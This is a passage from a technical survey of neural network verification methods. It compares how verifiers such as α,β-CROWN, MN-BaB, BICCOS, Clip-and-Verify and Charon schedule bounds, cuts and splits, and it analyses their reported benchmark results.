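| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |

The slower solvers clearly helped on the 6×100 MNIST network. But on the first and last networks in the table, RefineZono took over a thousand times as long as DeepPoly to verify the same share of images. Much of its work there compensated for a loose starting bound. Singh and colleagues expected better results from starting with DeepPoly.

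They also tested the neuron ranking by reversing it on the 9×200 network, so that the lowest-ranked neurons got the most solver time. The running time hardly changed, but RefineZono failed to verify two images that it had verified with the original ranking. The ranking seems to help, but two images out of at most 100 is weak evidence.

### Zonotopes, star sets and then splits

nnenum, a verifier by Stanley Bak, applies a fixed order to whole sets of inputs. It begins with three types of zonotope, which enclose the ReLU in different shapes. No single shape is always the tightest, and all three are fast to compute. If they leave the property undecided, nnenum tries star sets, which also carry linear constraints and need linear programs to find a neuron's range. It splits on a ReLU only if the star sets fail too.

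This order suits the ACAS Xu networks, whose six layers of 50 ReLUs keep each linear program small. Bak reports that nnenum outperformed every other tool on that benchmark at the first verification competition, in 2020. The competition compared whole tools, so its results do not separate the effect of the order from the effect of a fast implementation.

### Linear programs as a fallback

Xu and colleagues put linear programs at the end of the sequence for a different reason. Their linear bounds can miss contradictory phase assumptions, and the linear programs are there to catch them.

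The example in their proof has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons, with f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The function is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 is true. In the subproblem where the first neuron is off and the second is on, the linear bound is computed for −x and equals −1, and there are no neurons left to split.

Once every phase is fixed, each neuron's input is a linear function of x, so a linear program can include x < 0 and x ≥ 0 as constraints. No input meets both, so the verifier discards the subproblem.

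To be complete, a verifier needs this check only for subproblems with no unstable neurons left, but Xu and colleagues' algorithm runs it sooner. It switches to linear programs when the list of open subproblems exceeds 12,000, a limit they chose because of GPU memory. If a linear program closes a subproblem, the algorithm tries the parent next, since closing the parent also removes all its other descendants.

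This fallback was probably rare in practice. Queries in the easy and medium groups averaged 2,589 and 9,233 subproblems in total, so an average query in either group never had 12,000 open at once. The fallback would also have been slow. BaBSR, the linear-programming verifier in the same comparison, took about 0.9 seconds per subproblem on the easy group. At that rate, 12,000 subproblems would take about three hours, well over the one-hour time limit, although several processor cores or an early success with a parent subproblem could shorten this. The main purpose of the fallback was to guarantee completeness.

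The speed came from the earlier steps in the sequence. On the easy queries, one-pass bounds in GPU batches took 587 seconds on average, compared with 522 for BaBSR, because the bounds were too loose for the GPU to make up the difference. Optimised bounds took 94 seconds without batches and 12 with them.

β-CROWN's multipliers make this fallback unnecessary, so α,β-CROWN can use one family of bounds from the first pass to the end of the search.

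### The order of methods in α,β-CROWN

For a typical image-classification query, α,β-CROWN can run the following steps, depending on its settings:

1. An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample. It starts from many inputs, moves each in the direction that lowers the margin, and returns it to the allowed region after every step. The defaults that MathWorks lists are 64 starting points and 100 steps.
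2. A CROWN pass computes a first lower bound for each rival label.
3. The verifier drops the labels that CROWN has already proved, if the user has turned this option on.
4. α-CROWN optimises the bounds for the remaining labels, up to a fixed number of iterations.
5. Branch and bound splits the query and uses optimised linear bounds on the subproblems.
6. An integer-programming solver takes over from branch and bound, or tightens ranges for it, where the user has configured this.

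MathWorks' interface offers only branch and bound or no complete verifier at all, so the last step requires α,β-CROWN's own configuration files.

In their tutorial on control problems, Li and colleagues explain that the initial bounding pass also supplies neuron ranges for branch and bound. The verifier looks for counterexamples again during branch and bound, where the smaller subproblems can make them easier to find.

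How much work the third step saves depends on the network, and it saves the least on the queries that take longest. On the easier MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues could rule out an average of 6.6 of the nine rival labels from ranges alone. The average was 3.1 on the adversarially trained version and zero on the network with a single hidden layer.

A MathWorks example uses only the early steps, an attack and CROWN without branch and bound, to verify 20 digit images with pixel changes of up to 0.01. The attack finds counterexamples for 13 images, CROWN proves four robust, and three remain undecided. Deciding those three would require the later steps.

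These counts also help explain why the attack usually comes first. Suppose the attack takes time t_A and settles a query with probability p_A, while the bounding pass takes t_B and succeeds with probability p_B. The average time for the two steps is

- attack first: t_A + (1 − p_A) × t_B
- bound first: t_B + (1 − p_B) × t_A

Starting with the attack is faster if p_A/t_A is greater than p_B/t_B. In the MathWorks example, p_A is 0.65 and p_B is 0.2, so the attack should come first unless it takes more than 3.25 times as long as the bounding pass. On a benchmark where nearly all properties are true, an attack would rarely succeed, so starting with the bounding pass could be faster. A fixed sequence is based on one assumed mix of queries, so users adjust it for each benchmark.

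### Switching bounds after 20 seconds

Such adjustments can be extensive, as in the sequence for ACAS Xu. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the settings that α,β-CROWN's developers published for this benchmark. These settings turn off the initial incomplete verification, no longer run the attack first, and split the input region, with up to 1,000 subproblems per batch.

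The search begins with CROWN and always splits the input with the widest range. If the query is still open after 20 seconds, the verifier starts bounding subproblems with α-CROWN and changes how it chooses splits. Li and colleagues describe the new method as multiplying the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. An input with a width of 0.6 and a coefficient of 2 scores 1.2, so the verifier would split it before one with a width of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1. After 80 seconds, the verifier also starts running attacks during the search.

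The bound and the splitting rule change at the same time, so a faster finish after 20 seconds would not show that α-CROWN caused it.

Without these settings, the switch effectively never happens, because the default patience is 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. A user who turns on input splitting with CROWN and leaves the patience at its default will get CROWN throughout. The MathWorks reference page gives the default as "108 seconds", evidently because the superscript was lost, since it also shows a batch size of 10⁹ as 109.

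The 20-second switch is practical because it needs only one number and no test bounds, and it adds no time to queries that finish sooner. The stratified rule, however, requires a tight bound at the root of every query before it can be applied. The switch is also based on total running time, which is what users usually limit.

There is also a theoretical argument for a time trigger. Suppose a search with the tighter bound would take time T from the start, and the verifier switches to that bound after exactly T. If the search with the looser bound finishes first, the verifier takes no longer than it would with that bound alone. Otherwise, the total is at most 2T, provided that the open subproblems take no longer than the whole query would have taken with the tighter bound. The schedule therefore never takes more than twice as long as the faster of the two bounds alone. However, T varies between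 queries, while the switching time is the same for all of them.

### What elapsed time leaves out

The time since a run started contains very little information about any one subproblem. After 20 seconds, α-CROWN handles every subproblem the search visits, including those CROWN would have closed immediately. With 10 iterations, it takes at least ten times as long as CROWN on each one.

Three invented queries show when this matters:

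| Time with CROWN throughout | Time with a switch after 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s |
| 25 s | up to about 70 s |
| 600 s | about 50 s |

The first query finishes before the switch. The second has only five seconds of work left, but this could take 50 seconds with α-CROWN if the tighter bound saves no splits. For the third, α-CROWN is assumed to need 30 seconds to close everything that CROWN left open. The switch greatly speeds up the hardest query but can slow down one that was nearly done, because elapsed time alone doesn't distinguish the two.

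Tracking whether the number of open subproblems is rising or falling would help to distinguish the last two. If the number is falling quickly, verification with the faster bound will probably finish soon. If it has been rising for 20 seconds, a tighter bound is more likely to be worthwhile. The documented time trigger does not use this information.

Hardware also affects how far the search gets before the switch. Alberti, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, added the same ACAS Xu settings to CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers. The file keeps the 20-second and 80-second limits and a comment about bounding 1,000 subproblems on a GPU, but CAISAR's command runs α,β-CROWN on a CPU. Suppose the GPU could bound 50,000 subproblems per second and the CPU 1,000. For the same query, the switch would then come after a million subproblems on the GPU and after 20,000 on the CPU.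 Even on one machine, other programs running at the same time could change the number of subproblems bounded before the switch.

Triggers that count subproblems avoid this problem. De Palma and colleagues' older scheme switched at 200 open subproblems, and Xu and colleagues' fallback starts at 12,000. If the search is otherwise identical, the switch happens at the same point on a slow machine as on a fast one. But the count still describes the whole search, and the limit of 12,000 came from the memory of a particular GPU.

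If a clock or a count triggers the switch late, the faster bound may already have split one subproblem into hundreds that the tighter bound could have closed together. The open subproblems can then take much longer than a fresh start, and the limit of 2T no longer holds. Xu and colleagues' step back to the parent reduces this loss by looking for a larger subproblem that the slower method can close. The α,β-CROWN options that MathWorks documents include no similar step for input splitting.

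### Running a slow solver at intervals

A verifier can alternate between a fast method and a slow one instead of switching permanently. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) does this, and sets the interval according to how long each method takes.

The fast method is β-CROWN, which supplies lower bounds. The slow one looks for an upper bound on the smallest margin, meaning an actual input with a low margin. It writes the input z of each unstable neuron as p − q, with

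p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p × q = 0.

At least one of p and q must be zero, so p is exactly ReLU(z). Any solution that meets these conditions corresponds to a real run of the network, and a negative margin there is a counterexample. The problem is non-convex, so the solver finds a local minimum that may not be the global one. The solver therefore searches for counterexamples as an adversarial attack does, but more thoroughly.

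E-Globe solves this problem once at the root. During branch and bound, it solves it again only after a set number of β-CROWN bounds, τ. If one solve takes r times as long as one bound, the solver's share of the running time is

r / (τ + r).

The recommended setting makes τ roughly equal to r, so the solver takes about half the running time. If its results never help, the run takes about twice as long as it would without the solver. Setting τ to 9r would limit the solver's share to 10%, but the verifier might take longer to find a counterexample.

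The right interval depends on the query. On ten MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a solve took 1.36 seconds on average and an α-CROWN bound took 0.11, so a reasonable interval would be about 12 bounds. With changes of up to 0.01, the times were 0.38 and 0.10 seconds, and the interval would be about four. These intervals are rough guides, since E-Globe uses β-CROWN during the search and a GPU can compute many bounds at once. Starting each solve from the parent's solution made it two to five times faster on a representative query, which would allow shorter intervals.

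Such an interval adapts to slower hardware better than a fixed 20 seconds, as long as the user measures both times on the same machine. It also limits the loss from a poor choice of method, because the fast bounds continue throughout.

E-Globe's slow upper-bound solver finds much better upper bounds than a standard attack. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, it reached the best possible upper bound every time, while the attack did so for 42%. But the attack took only 0.002 seconds on average, so it still makes sense as a first step. On queries with more than about 120 unstable neurons, E-Globe's solver was typically about a hundred times faster than an integer-programming solver. Many of the integer programs hit the 2,500-second time limit. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 or 256 ReLUs.

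The comparison with integer programming is uneven because only the integer program proves that its minimum is global. E-Globe as a whole stops when its upper and lower bounds are within a tolerance ε of each other, so it may fail to decide cases where the margin is very close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore class it as formally incomplete.

An upper bound also cannot prove that a true property holds, but E-Globe still uses it to guide splitting, favouring splits that match the ReLU phases at the best input found so far. On one hard query, this raised the lower bound faster than the standard splitting rule, most clearly after about 200 rounds. On the same query, the solver found an upper bound close to the true minimum within the first few rounds, and nearly all later progress came from β-CROWN. Matching the interval between solves to the solver's running time limited the time spent on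 further solves, but did not account for how little they could still improve the upper bound.

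## Multi-neuron constraints and cuts for the subproblems that remain

When an optimised linear bound fails, a verifier can add constraints tighter than the triangle relaxation and keep bounding subproblems on a GPU, which is less drastic than calling an exact solver. Since 2022, several verifiers have done this by putting the constraints into CROWN's backward pass. They differ in where they get the constraints and how much of the search they apply them to.

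### How a constraint enters the backward pass

β-CROWN already adds each split condition to the margin with a multiplier, and any other linear constraint can enter the same way. For a constraint written as g ≤ 0, the verifier adds γ × g, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0.

In the three-neuron example, f = c − y₁ − y₂ + y₃, the useful joint constraint was y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. Adding it with multiplier γ gives

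c − (1 − γ)(y₁ + y₂) + y₃ − γ(x₁ + 1).

The constraint takes over a share γ of the weight on y₁ and y₂, which leaves less for the triangle's loose upper lines. With γ between 0 and 1 and a slope of 1 for the third ReLU, the backward pass returns c − 2.2 + γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the triangle's bound, γ = 0.5 gives c − 1.7, and γ = 1 gives the true minimum, c − 1.2. Raising γ above 1 loosens the bound again, to c − 1.6 at γ = 1.5 even with the best slopes. All of these bounds are valid.

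### MN-BaB: joint constraints on every subproblem

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* presents MN-BaB, which extended this technique to multi-neuron constraints. MN-BaB generates its constraints with the method of PRIMA, one of the verifiers in the earlier timing comparison. PRIMA approximates, for groups of neurons in one ReLU layer, the convex hull of their joint inputs and outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the neurons can produce.

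At each ReLU layer, the backward pass first adds the joint constraints with their multipliers γ, then replaces the ReLU outputs with lines of adjustable slope α, and finally adds the split conditions with multipliers β. Gradient ascent improves all three sets of parameters together. MN-BaB computes the neuron ranges the same way, and after a split it recomputes only the ranges in later layers.

MN-BaB computes a one-pass bound and then the refined bound for every subproblem. The paper gives no rule for reserving the refined bound for harder subproblems.

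Its ablation study used two residual networks with the same architecture and 10,340 activation neurons each. ResNet6-A is harder to verify because it had weaker regularisation than ResNet6-B. The table gives how many of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images were proved robust to pixel changes of up to 1/255, and the average time per image. Both versions with splitting choose splits with the BaBSR rule.

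| Method | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron bounds, no splitting | 30, 0.4 s | 58, 0.7 s |
| Joint constraints, no splitting | 39, 13.2 s | 61, 4.1 s |
| Single-neuron bounds with splitting | 42, 247.1 s | 61, 78.3 s |
| Joint constraints with splitting | 47, 212.8 s | 63, 65.5 s |

Property by property, the joint constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach the same lower bound by two to three orders of magnitude, but average time fell by only 14% and 16%. Timeouts explain much of the difference. Attacks left at most 75 images on ResNet6-A that could be robust, so the search without joint constraints failed on at least 33 of them and the search with them on 28. If each of those ran to the 600-second limit, timeouts account for about 198 of the average 247 seconds without joint constraints and 168 of the 213 with them, leaving 49 and 45 seconds for everything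 else. Nearly all of the measured saving therefore seems to come from having five fewer timeouts. On the other images, the extra time spent computing bounds offset most of the time saved by solving fewer subproblems.

The two middle rows of the table support trying joint constraints before any split. On ResNet6-B, using them at the root verified as many images as a full search without them, in about a twentieth of the time. At the root, they still took 33 times as long as single-neuron bounds on ResNet6-A and 6 times as long on ResNet6-B.

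MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neuron to split. A large γ means the bound depends heavily on its constraint, so the verifier scores each neuron by adding up γ times the size of the neuron's coefficients. In the three-neuron example, the joint constraint is y₁ + y₂ − z₁/2 − z₂/2 ≤ 1. At γ = 1, the first two neurons each score 1 + ½ = 1.5 and the third scores 0, so the search would split on one of the first two. On ResNet6-A, this rule raised the number of proofs from 47 to 51, and adjusting the scores for the time each split takes raised it to 55.

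The paper credits the constraints with verifying 20% more images in about 22% less time, but those figures match a comparison in which the splitting rule also changed. When both versions used cost-adjusted BaBSR splits, the constraints raised the number of verified images from 46 to 48 and cut the average time by 8%. β-CROWN verified 52 images on the same network without joint constraints, so the splitting rule and the rest of the implementation evidently mattered at least as much as the constraints.

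On two MNIST networks, MN-BaB did worse than ERAN, which combines PRIMA with a partial integer program. ERAN verified every image that attacks had not broken, so an exact solver was the better last step there. MN-BaB did best on networks where integer programming was too slow. On ResNet8-A, for example, it verified 23 images, compared with 18 for β-CROWN and 11 for ERAN.

### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

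GCP-CROWN (2022) gets its constraints from a general-purpose integer-programming solver, which routinely generates cuts to tighten its own linear programs. Suppose the solver has derived a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5, where each a is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Both variables must be whole numbers, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 also holds. The new constraint removes fractional points such as a₁ = a₂ = ¾ without removing any on/off combination that the original constraint allowed.

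*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes how GCP-CROWN uses these cuts. GCP-CROWN gives the whole query to a solver, which can run in parallel with the search, and adds the solver's cuts to the bound computed on the GPU. A cut can combine the inputs, outputs and on/off variables of neurons in any layer. Each cut has its own multiplier, and all subproblems share the same set of cuts.

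On oval22, a competition benchmark of small image classifiers, GCP-CROWN proved 25 properties and β-CROWN proved 20. Fetching the cuts adds a few seconds to a run, but the main limitation is network size. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, the solver cplex could not finish its first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts and GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN.

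### Cuts from subproblems that are already closed

The same paper introduces BICCOS (Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with Constraint Strengthening), which needs no outside solver because it gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the search closes the subproblem where neurons 1 and 2 are both on. No counterexample can then have a₁ = a₂ = 1, so the verifier can add

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

For a longer path, the cut requires the sum of the variables for neurons fixed on, minus the sum for neurons fixed off, to be at most one less than the number fixed on. The cut excludes some real behaviour of the network, but only where the search has already proved the margin positive.

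In the three-neuron example with c = 1.5, the subproblem where the first two neurons are both on is verified with a bound of 0.3. The resulting cut limits y₁ + y₂ to 2, because each yᵢ is at most 2aᵢ. In a new search, this cut would raise the root's bound from −0.7 to −0.5.

However, the cut has no effect in the search that produced it. Every other subproblem lies on the opposite side of at least one of the splits, so neuron 1 or neuron 2 is off and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 already holds. BICCOS deals with this in two ways.

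BICCOS first tries to shorten the cut. Suppose the closed path had fixed neurons 1, 2 and 3 on, which gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 2. This cut adds nothing where neuron 3 is off. But if the bound stays positive after the verifier stops fixing neuron 3, the shorter cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 is also valid, and it can tighten subproblems where neuron 3 is off. BICCOS keeps every split with a positive multiplier, since the current bound depends on it. It drops a split if its multiplier is zero and it ranks in the lower half by how much it raised the bound when the search introduced it. BICCOS then recomputes the bound and keeps the shorter cut only if the bound is still positive.

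The experiments used one round of shortening per closed subproblem, during the first 40 iterations of the search. BICCOS also merges cuts where it can. For example, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and a₁ ≤ a₂ together force a₁ to be 0. BICCOS searches level by level instead of following one branch down because subproblems near the root have few splits, so their cuts are short.

The other remedy is to grow several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits. A cut that is redundant in its own tree can be useful in another. After five rounds, BICCOS keeps the tree it expanded most often, along with all the cuts. This preliminary search takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts takes another 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries.

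The table gives the number of properties each method proved and its average time:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 23 s | 25, 32 s | 26, 60 s |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119, 15 s | 119, 19 s | 125, 13 s |
| Tiny ImageNet (2024) | 135, 29 s | 134, 32 s | 140, 14 s |

The oval22 result for BICCOS also relies on solver-generated cuts. With only its own cuts, BICCOS proved 22 properties there, fewer than GCP-CROWN. So the inferred cuts are weaker than the solver's on small networks, but they remain available on large ones, which is their advantage. Growing several trees helped little. It raised the share of properties proved from 52.0% to 52.5% on CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and slightly lowered the number proved on oval22 and CIFAR-100.

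A later test found smaller gains. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) reran BICCOS and β-CROWN on a different GPU in *Clip-and-Verify*, which shares several authors with the BICCOS paper. BICCOS proved 121 CIFAR-100 properties against 119 for β-CROWN, and 138 Tiny ImageNet properties against 135. It was also slightly slower on average on both datasets, though it had been faster in the original test.

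The average number of subproblems is hard to compare across methods because each method's average covers only the hard queries it proved. On CNN-B-Adv, the average fell from about 18,100 with β-CROWN to 9,800 with basic BICCOS. On another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Mix-4, it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600 as the share of queries proved went from 51% to 55%. A method that proves more difficult queries can have a higher average even if it needs fewer subproblems on each one.

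### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

A verifier can also limit the work by generating joint constraints for only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, does this once per query, before the search starts. It picks the neurons with an adapted splitting rule, on the reasoning that a neuron is worth splitting when its single-neuron relaxation is too loose.

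For each unstable neuron, the method computes linear bounds on the network's output separately for each phase. It combines these bounds and scores the neuron by the average width of the output range they allow. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and selects that layer's two or three highest-scoring neurons.

The paper illustrates this with a small network, using a simpler score, the width of each neuron's range. The first hidden layer has unstable neurons with scores of 10 and 2, and the second has scores of 8 and 12. The second layer has the higher total, 20 against 12, so the method generates eight constraints for its two neurons. These raise the output's lower bound from −0.15 to 0.1, which settles the query. Using both layers would take twelve constraints and give the same bound.

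The researchers tested the method in the verifier Marabou on fully connected MNIST classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Each query ran on a dual-core machine with 4 GB of memory for up to 14,100 seconds, or nearly four hours. Marabou used one-pass bounds for the rest of the search, so the versions differed only in the initial bound. The table shows how many queries each version solved:

| Activations and size | Queries | One-pass | Chosen neurons | Random neurons | Nearly all neurons |
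|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 18 |

Of the 99 queries gained over one-pass bounds, 65 come from the 8×100 network. Random selection did just as well there, so the benefit came from having some joint constraints, whichever neurons they involved. The selection rule made a difference on only two of the six networks, where it solved 28 more queries than random selection.

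The method also solves linear programs that use the new constraints to tighten neuron ranges. The gain seems to come from the constraints rather than from the linear programs alone, because a related method that uses linear programs without joint constraints solved 194 queries in the same setting, fewer than the 202 solved with one-pass bounds.

Generating constraints for nearly every neuron usually took too long, but it solved all 36 queries on the network with products and softmax within the four-hour limit, averaging 6,485 seconds. Generating them only for chosen neurons solved 29 of those queries, averaging 54 seconds. With a limit of a few minutes, choosing neurons would have been clearly better.

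Allowing up to ten rounds of tightening instead of one solved only three more queries and raised the average time from 451 to 619 seconds. On most of the networks, dozens of easy queries ran faster with one-pass bounds alone, because Marabou generated the joint constraints even for queries that didn't need them.

### Choosing which neuron ranges to tighten

Clip-and-Verify tightens the neuron ranges themselves during the search, using linear bounds it has already computed. α,β-CROWN, like BaDNB, usually keeps the ranges from the root throughout the search.

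Each split gives a linear condition on the network's inputs. In an example from the paper, x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons have inputs

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

At the root, z₂ can be as high as 5. The branch z₁ ≤ 0 requires 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Over this smaller box, z₂ is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is off and the search doesn't have to split on it there. This method, which the paper calls relaxed clipping, shrinks the box once and uses the smaller box to tighten every neuron's range.

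Complete clipping applies the condition to each neuron directly and finds that z₂ is at most −3. With a single condition, the best multiplier lies at one of a few breakpoints, and the verifier finds it by sorting them. With several conditions, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which is fast but can miss the best combination. In the three-neuron example, z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 together force the third neuron off, but proving this requires moving both multipliers to ½ at once. Changing either one alone from zero does not improve the bound, so this method would leave z₃'s upper bound at 0.8.

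Complete clipping takes longer for each additional neuron, so the verifier has to choose. It ranks unstable neurons by

−l × u / (u − l) × w,

where l and u are the ends of the neuron's range and w measures how strongly its upper line pulls the margin down. The fraction is the height of the upper line at z = 0. It is 1 for a range from −2 to 2 but only about 0.1 for a range from −0.1 to 1.9, where the triangle is thin and a better range would gain little.

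Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer that get complete clipping. The table gives the average number of subproblems visited per query and the average time:

| Neurons tightened per layer | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 485, 16.3 s | 907, 26.2 s |
| 10 highest-scoring | 388, 16.2 s | 726, 26.1 s |
| 20 at random | 381, 18.1 s | 712, 29.1 s |
| 20 highest-scoring | 342, 15.1 s | 640, 24.3 s |
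| All unstable neurons | 278, 22.7 s | 521, 36.5 s |

Tightening every neuron gave the smallest trees but the longest running times. Compared with tightening only the 20 highest-scoring neurons, it reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 1.23 on both benchmarks, but the average time per subproblem, including any fixed set-up time, rose by a factor of about 1.85. It therefore failed the earlier test for N × c, because c rose by a larger factor than N fell.

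How the verifier chooses neurons also affects how many are worth tightening. Tightening 20 neurons instead of 10 made the search faster when the verifier chose the highest-scoring ones but slower when it chose them at random.

On CNN-A-Mix, a smaller CIFAR-10 network, tightening 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and proved 86 properties instead of 84. The average time was almost unchanged, at 4.24 seconds compared with 4.20 without clipping. The paper's text reports that selecting neurons saved up to 19% of the time, but its table shows no saving at any setting. Tightening all neurons raised the time to 8.23 seconds, and one property timed out.

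Tightening every neuron can also be the fastest choice. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, the total time fell steadily from 13.4 seconds with no neurons tightened to 7.7 seconds with all of them tightened. The search there splits the input region and visited 18 million subproblems without complete clipping, so there was far more splitting to avoid. On nn4sys, another benchmark with input splitting, complete clipping visited 20% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long.

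Tighter ranges also help when combined with cuts. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN proved 119 properties and BICCOS proved 121. Adding clipping raised these totals to 126 and 131, respectively.

### Uniform and adaptive use

Most of these systems decide in advance how much extra work to do, even if they choose its target during the run:

| System | Where it applies the tighter constraints or ranges | What it adapts |
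|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB | Every subproblem | The choice of splits |
| GCP-CROWN | Every subproblem, once the solver returns cuts | The set of cuts, as the solver finds them |
| BICCOS | All open subproblems | The set of cuts, as subproblems close |
| Partial multi-neuron relaxation | Two or three neurons, before the search | The choice of neurons for each query |
| Clip-and-Verify | Up to a fixed number of neurons per layer in each subproblem | The choice of neurons |

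None of the five methods compares the expected gain on a subproblem with the time the tighter bound would take. The stratified rule does, so De Palma and colleagues' Active Set solver, one source of the tighter bound in that line of work, runs only on subproblems that the search has marked as hard. BICCOS comes closest of the five, with an automatic mode that turns solver-generated cuts and the preliminary trees on or off according to the size of the network and the query. It makes that choice for the whole query, so an easy subproblem gets the same cuts as a hard one.

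In MN-BaB's experiments on ResNet6-A, single-neuron bounds at the root verified 30 of the 75 images that attacks had not broken, in 0.4 seconds on average. A verifier that stopped whenever this first bound was positive would need joint constraints at the root for only the other 45. For those, the results suggest trying joint constraints before splitting, since they verified nine more images at the root in about 13 seconds per image.

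## Predicting which bound a subproblem needs

A verifier that always starts with its fastest bound wastes the time spent computing it whenever that bound is too loose to verify the subproblem. If the verifier could predict this from the subproblem's features, it could start with a tighter bound.

### How much a prediction can save

Trying the cheap bound first saves time overall if it closes more than 1/r of the subproblems, where r is the overhead ratio, the tight bound's running time divided by the cheap bound's. With r = 10, skipping the cheap bound is worthwhile only when its probability of failing is above 90%. Even a correct skip saves little in that case. If the cheap bound takes one unit of time, a correct skip reduces the total from 11 units to 10, while a wrong one raises it from 1 to 10. With r = 2, a correct skip saves a third of the time.

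Prediction is more useful if it also covers whether the tight bound will succeed, because a failed tight bound wastes r units and the verifier still has to split. The stratified rule estimates this by comparing tree sizes, while a learned predictor would use earlier runs.

### Charon's policy

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, present Charon, a verifier that chooses a bound for each subproblem before computing any. It splits on the input region and handles each subproblem in four steps:

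1. A gradient attack searches for the input x* with the lowest margin. If that margin is no higher than a small tolerance δ, Charon reports x* as a counterexample and stops.
2. A learned policy picks the bound.
3. Charon computes that bound and closes the subproblem if it proves the property.
4. Otherwise, a second learned policy splits the region, and Charon repeats the steps on both parts.

The available bounds are intervals and zonotopes, each with a chosen number of disjuncts, which are sets that the analysis carries through the network separately. At a ReLU, for example, the analysis can cut a zonotope where the neuron's input changes sign and keep the two pieces separate, instead of enclosing both in one larger zonotope. This tightens the bound but takes longer. In one of the paper's examples, the proof fails with a single zonotope because it includes an output where two labels tie,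 but succeeds with two disjuncts.

The policy uses four features:

- the distance from the region's centre to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average width of the region's input ranges

Charon computes five weighted sums of four features, using 20 weights in total. It uses two of the sums to choose the bound, limiting each to a fixed range and converting it to a discrete choice. One selects intervals or zonotopes, and the other sets the number of disjuncts. The remaining three sums determine whether Charon splits the widest input or the most influential one, and where it places the cut between the centre and x*.

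As an invented example, suppose the first sum is 0.5 × gradient − margin, and Charon uses zonotopes if that sum is at least 0.5 and intervals otherwise. With a gradient of 2 and a margin of 3, the sum is −2, so Charon uses intervals. With the same gradient and a margin of 0.4, the sum is 0.6, so it uses zonotopes. This fits Anderson and colleagues' expectation that subproblems close to a violation need more precision.

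However, a weighted sum is a limited predictor because it cannot multiply the gradient by the width of the region. The margin can fall by roughly the gradient times the distance the input can move, so a steep gradient matters much more in a wide region than in a narrow one. Anderson and colleagues deliberately kept the policy small, partly to avoid overfitting and partly because their training method handles only a few tens of parameters.

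That method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of how the weights affect performance, uses it to pick promising weights, runs the verifier with them and updates the model. It needs no gradients, which suits this problem because a tiny change in a weight can switch the bound and abruptly change the running time.

The training set contained only 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. The researchers scored each set of weights on total running time, counting an unsolved property as 1,400 seconds, twice the time limit. A larger penalty would favour tighter, slower bounds. Testing one set of weights could take up to 12 × 700 = 8,400 seconds (2.3 hours) of processor time, though the researchers ran the properties in parallel.

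### Charon against fixed choices

The main comparison was between Charon and AI², a verifier that uses the same bound on every query. It used 602 robustness queries on seven MNIST and CIFAR networks. Each query allowed the brighter pixels of an image to become brighter still. Charon solved 84.7% more queries than AI² with plain zonotopes, and 59.7% more than AI² with up to 64 disjuncts. On queries that both tools solved, Charon was 1.12 times as fast as the plain version and 6.15 times as fast as the one with 64 disjuncts.

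These results do not isolate the policy's effect, because AI² neither splits the region nor looks for counterexamples. On the 585 queries for fully connected networks, Charon found 123 counterexamples, none of which AI² could have reported.

ReluVal is a closer comparison because it also splits the input region, using a hand-written strategy. It solved between 35% and 70% of the true properties that Charon proved. But ReluVal uses symbolic intervals, which Charon's library did not support, so the two tools differ in more than their strategy. Anderson and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep Charon's attack and splitting but use the same bound throughout, for example zonotopes with two disjuncts.

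Charon's results suggest that a policy can transfer between networks, since its policy was trained on a five-input network that controlled aircraft and tested on networks that classified images.

### Raising precision where it affects the output

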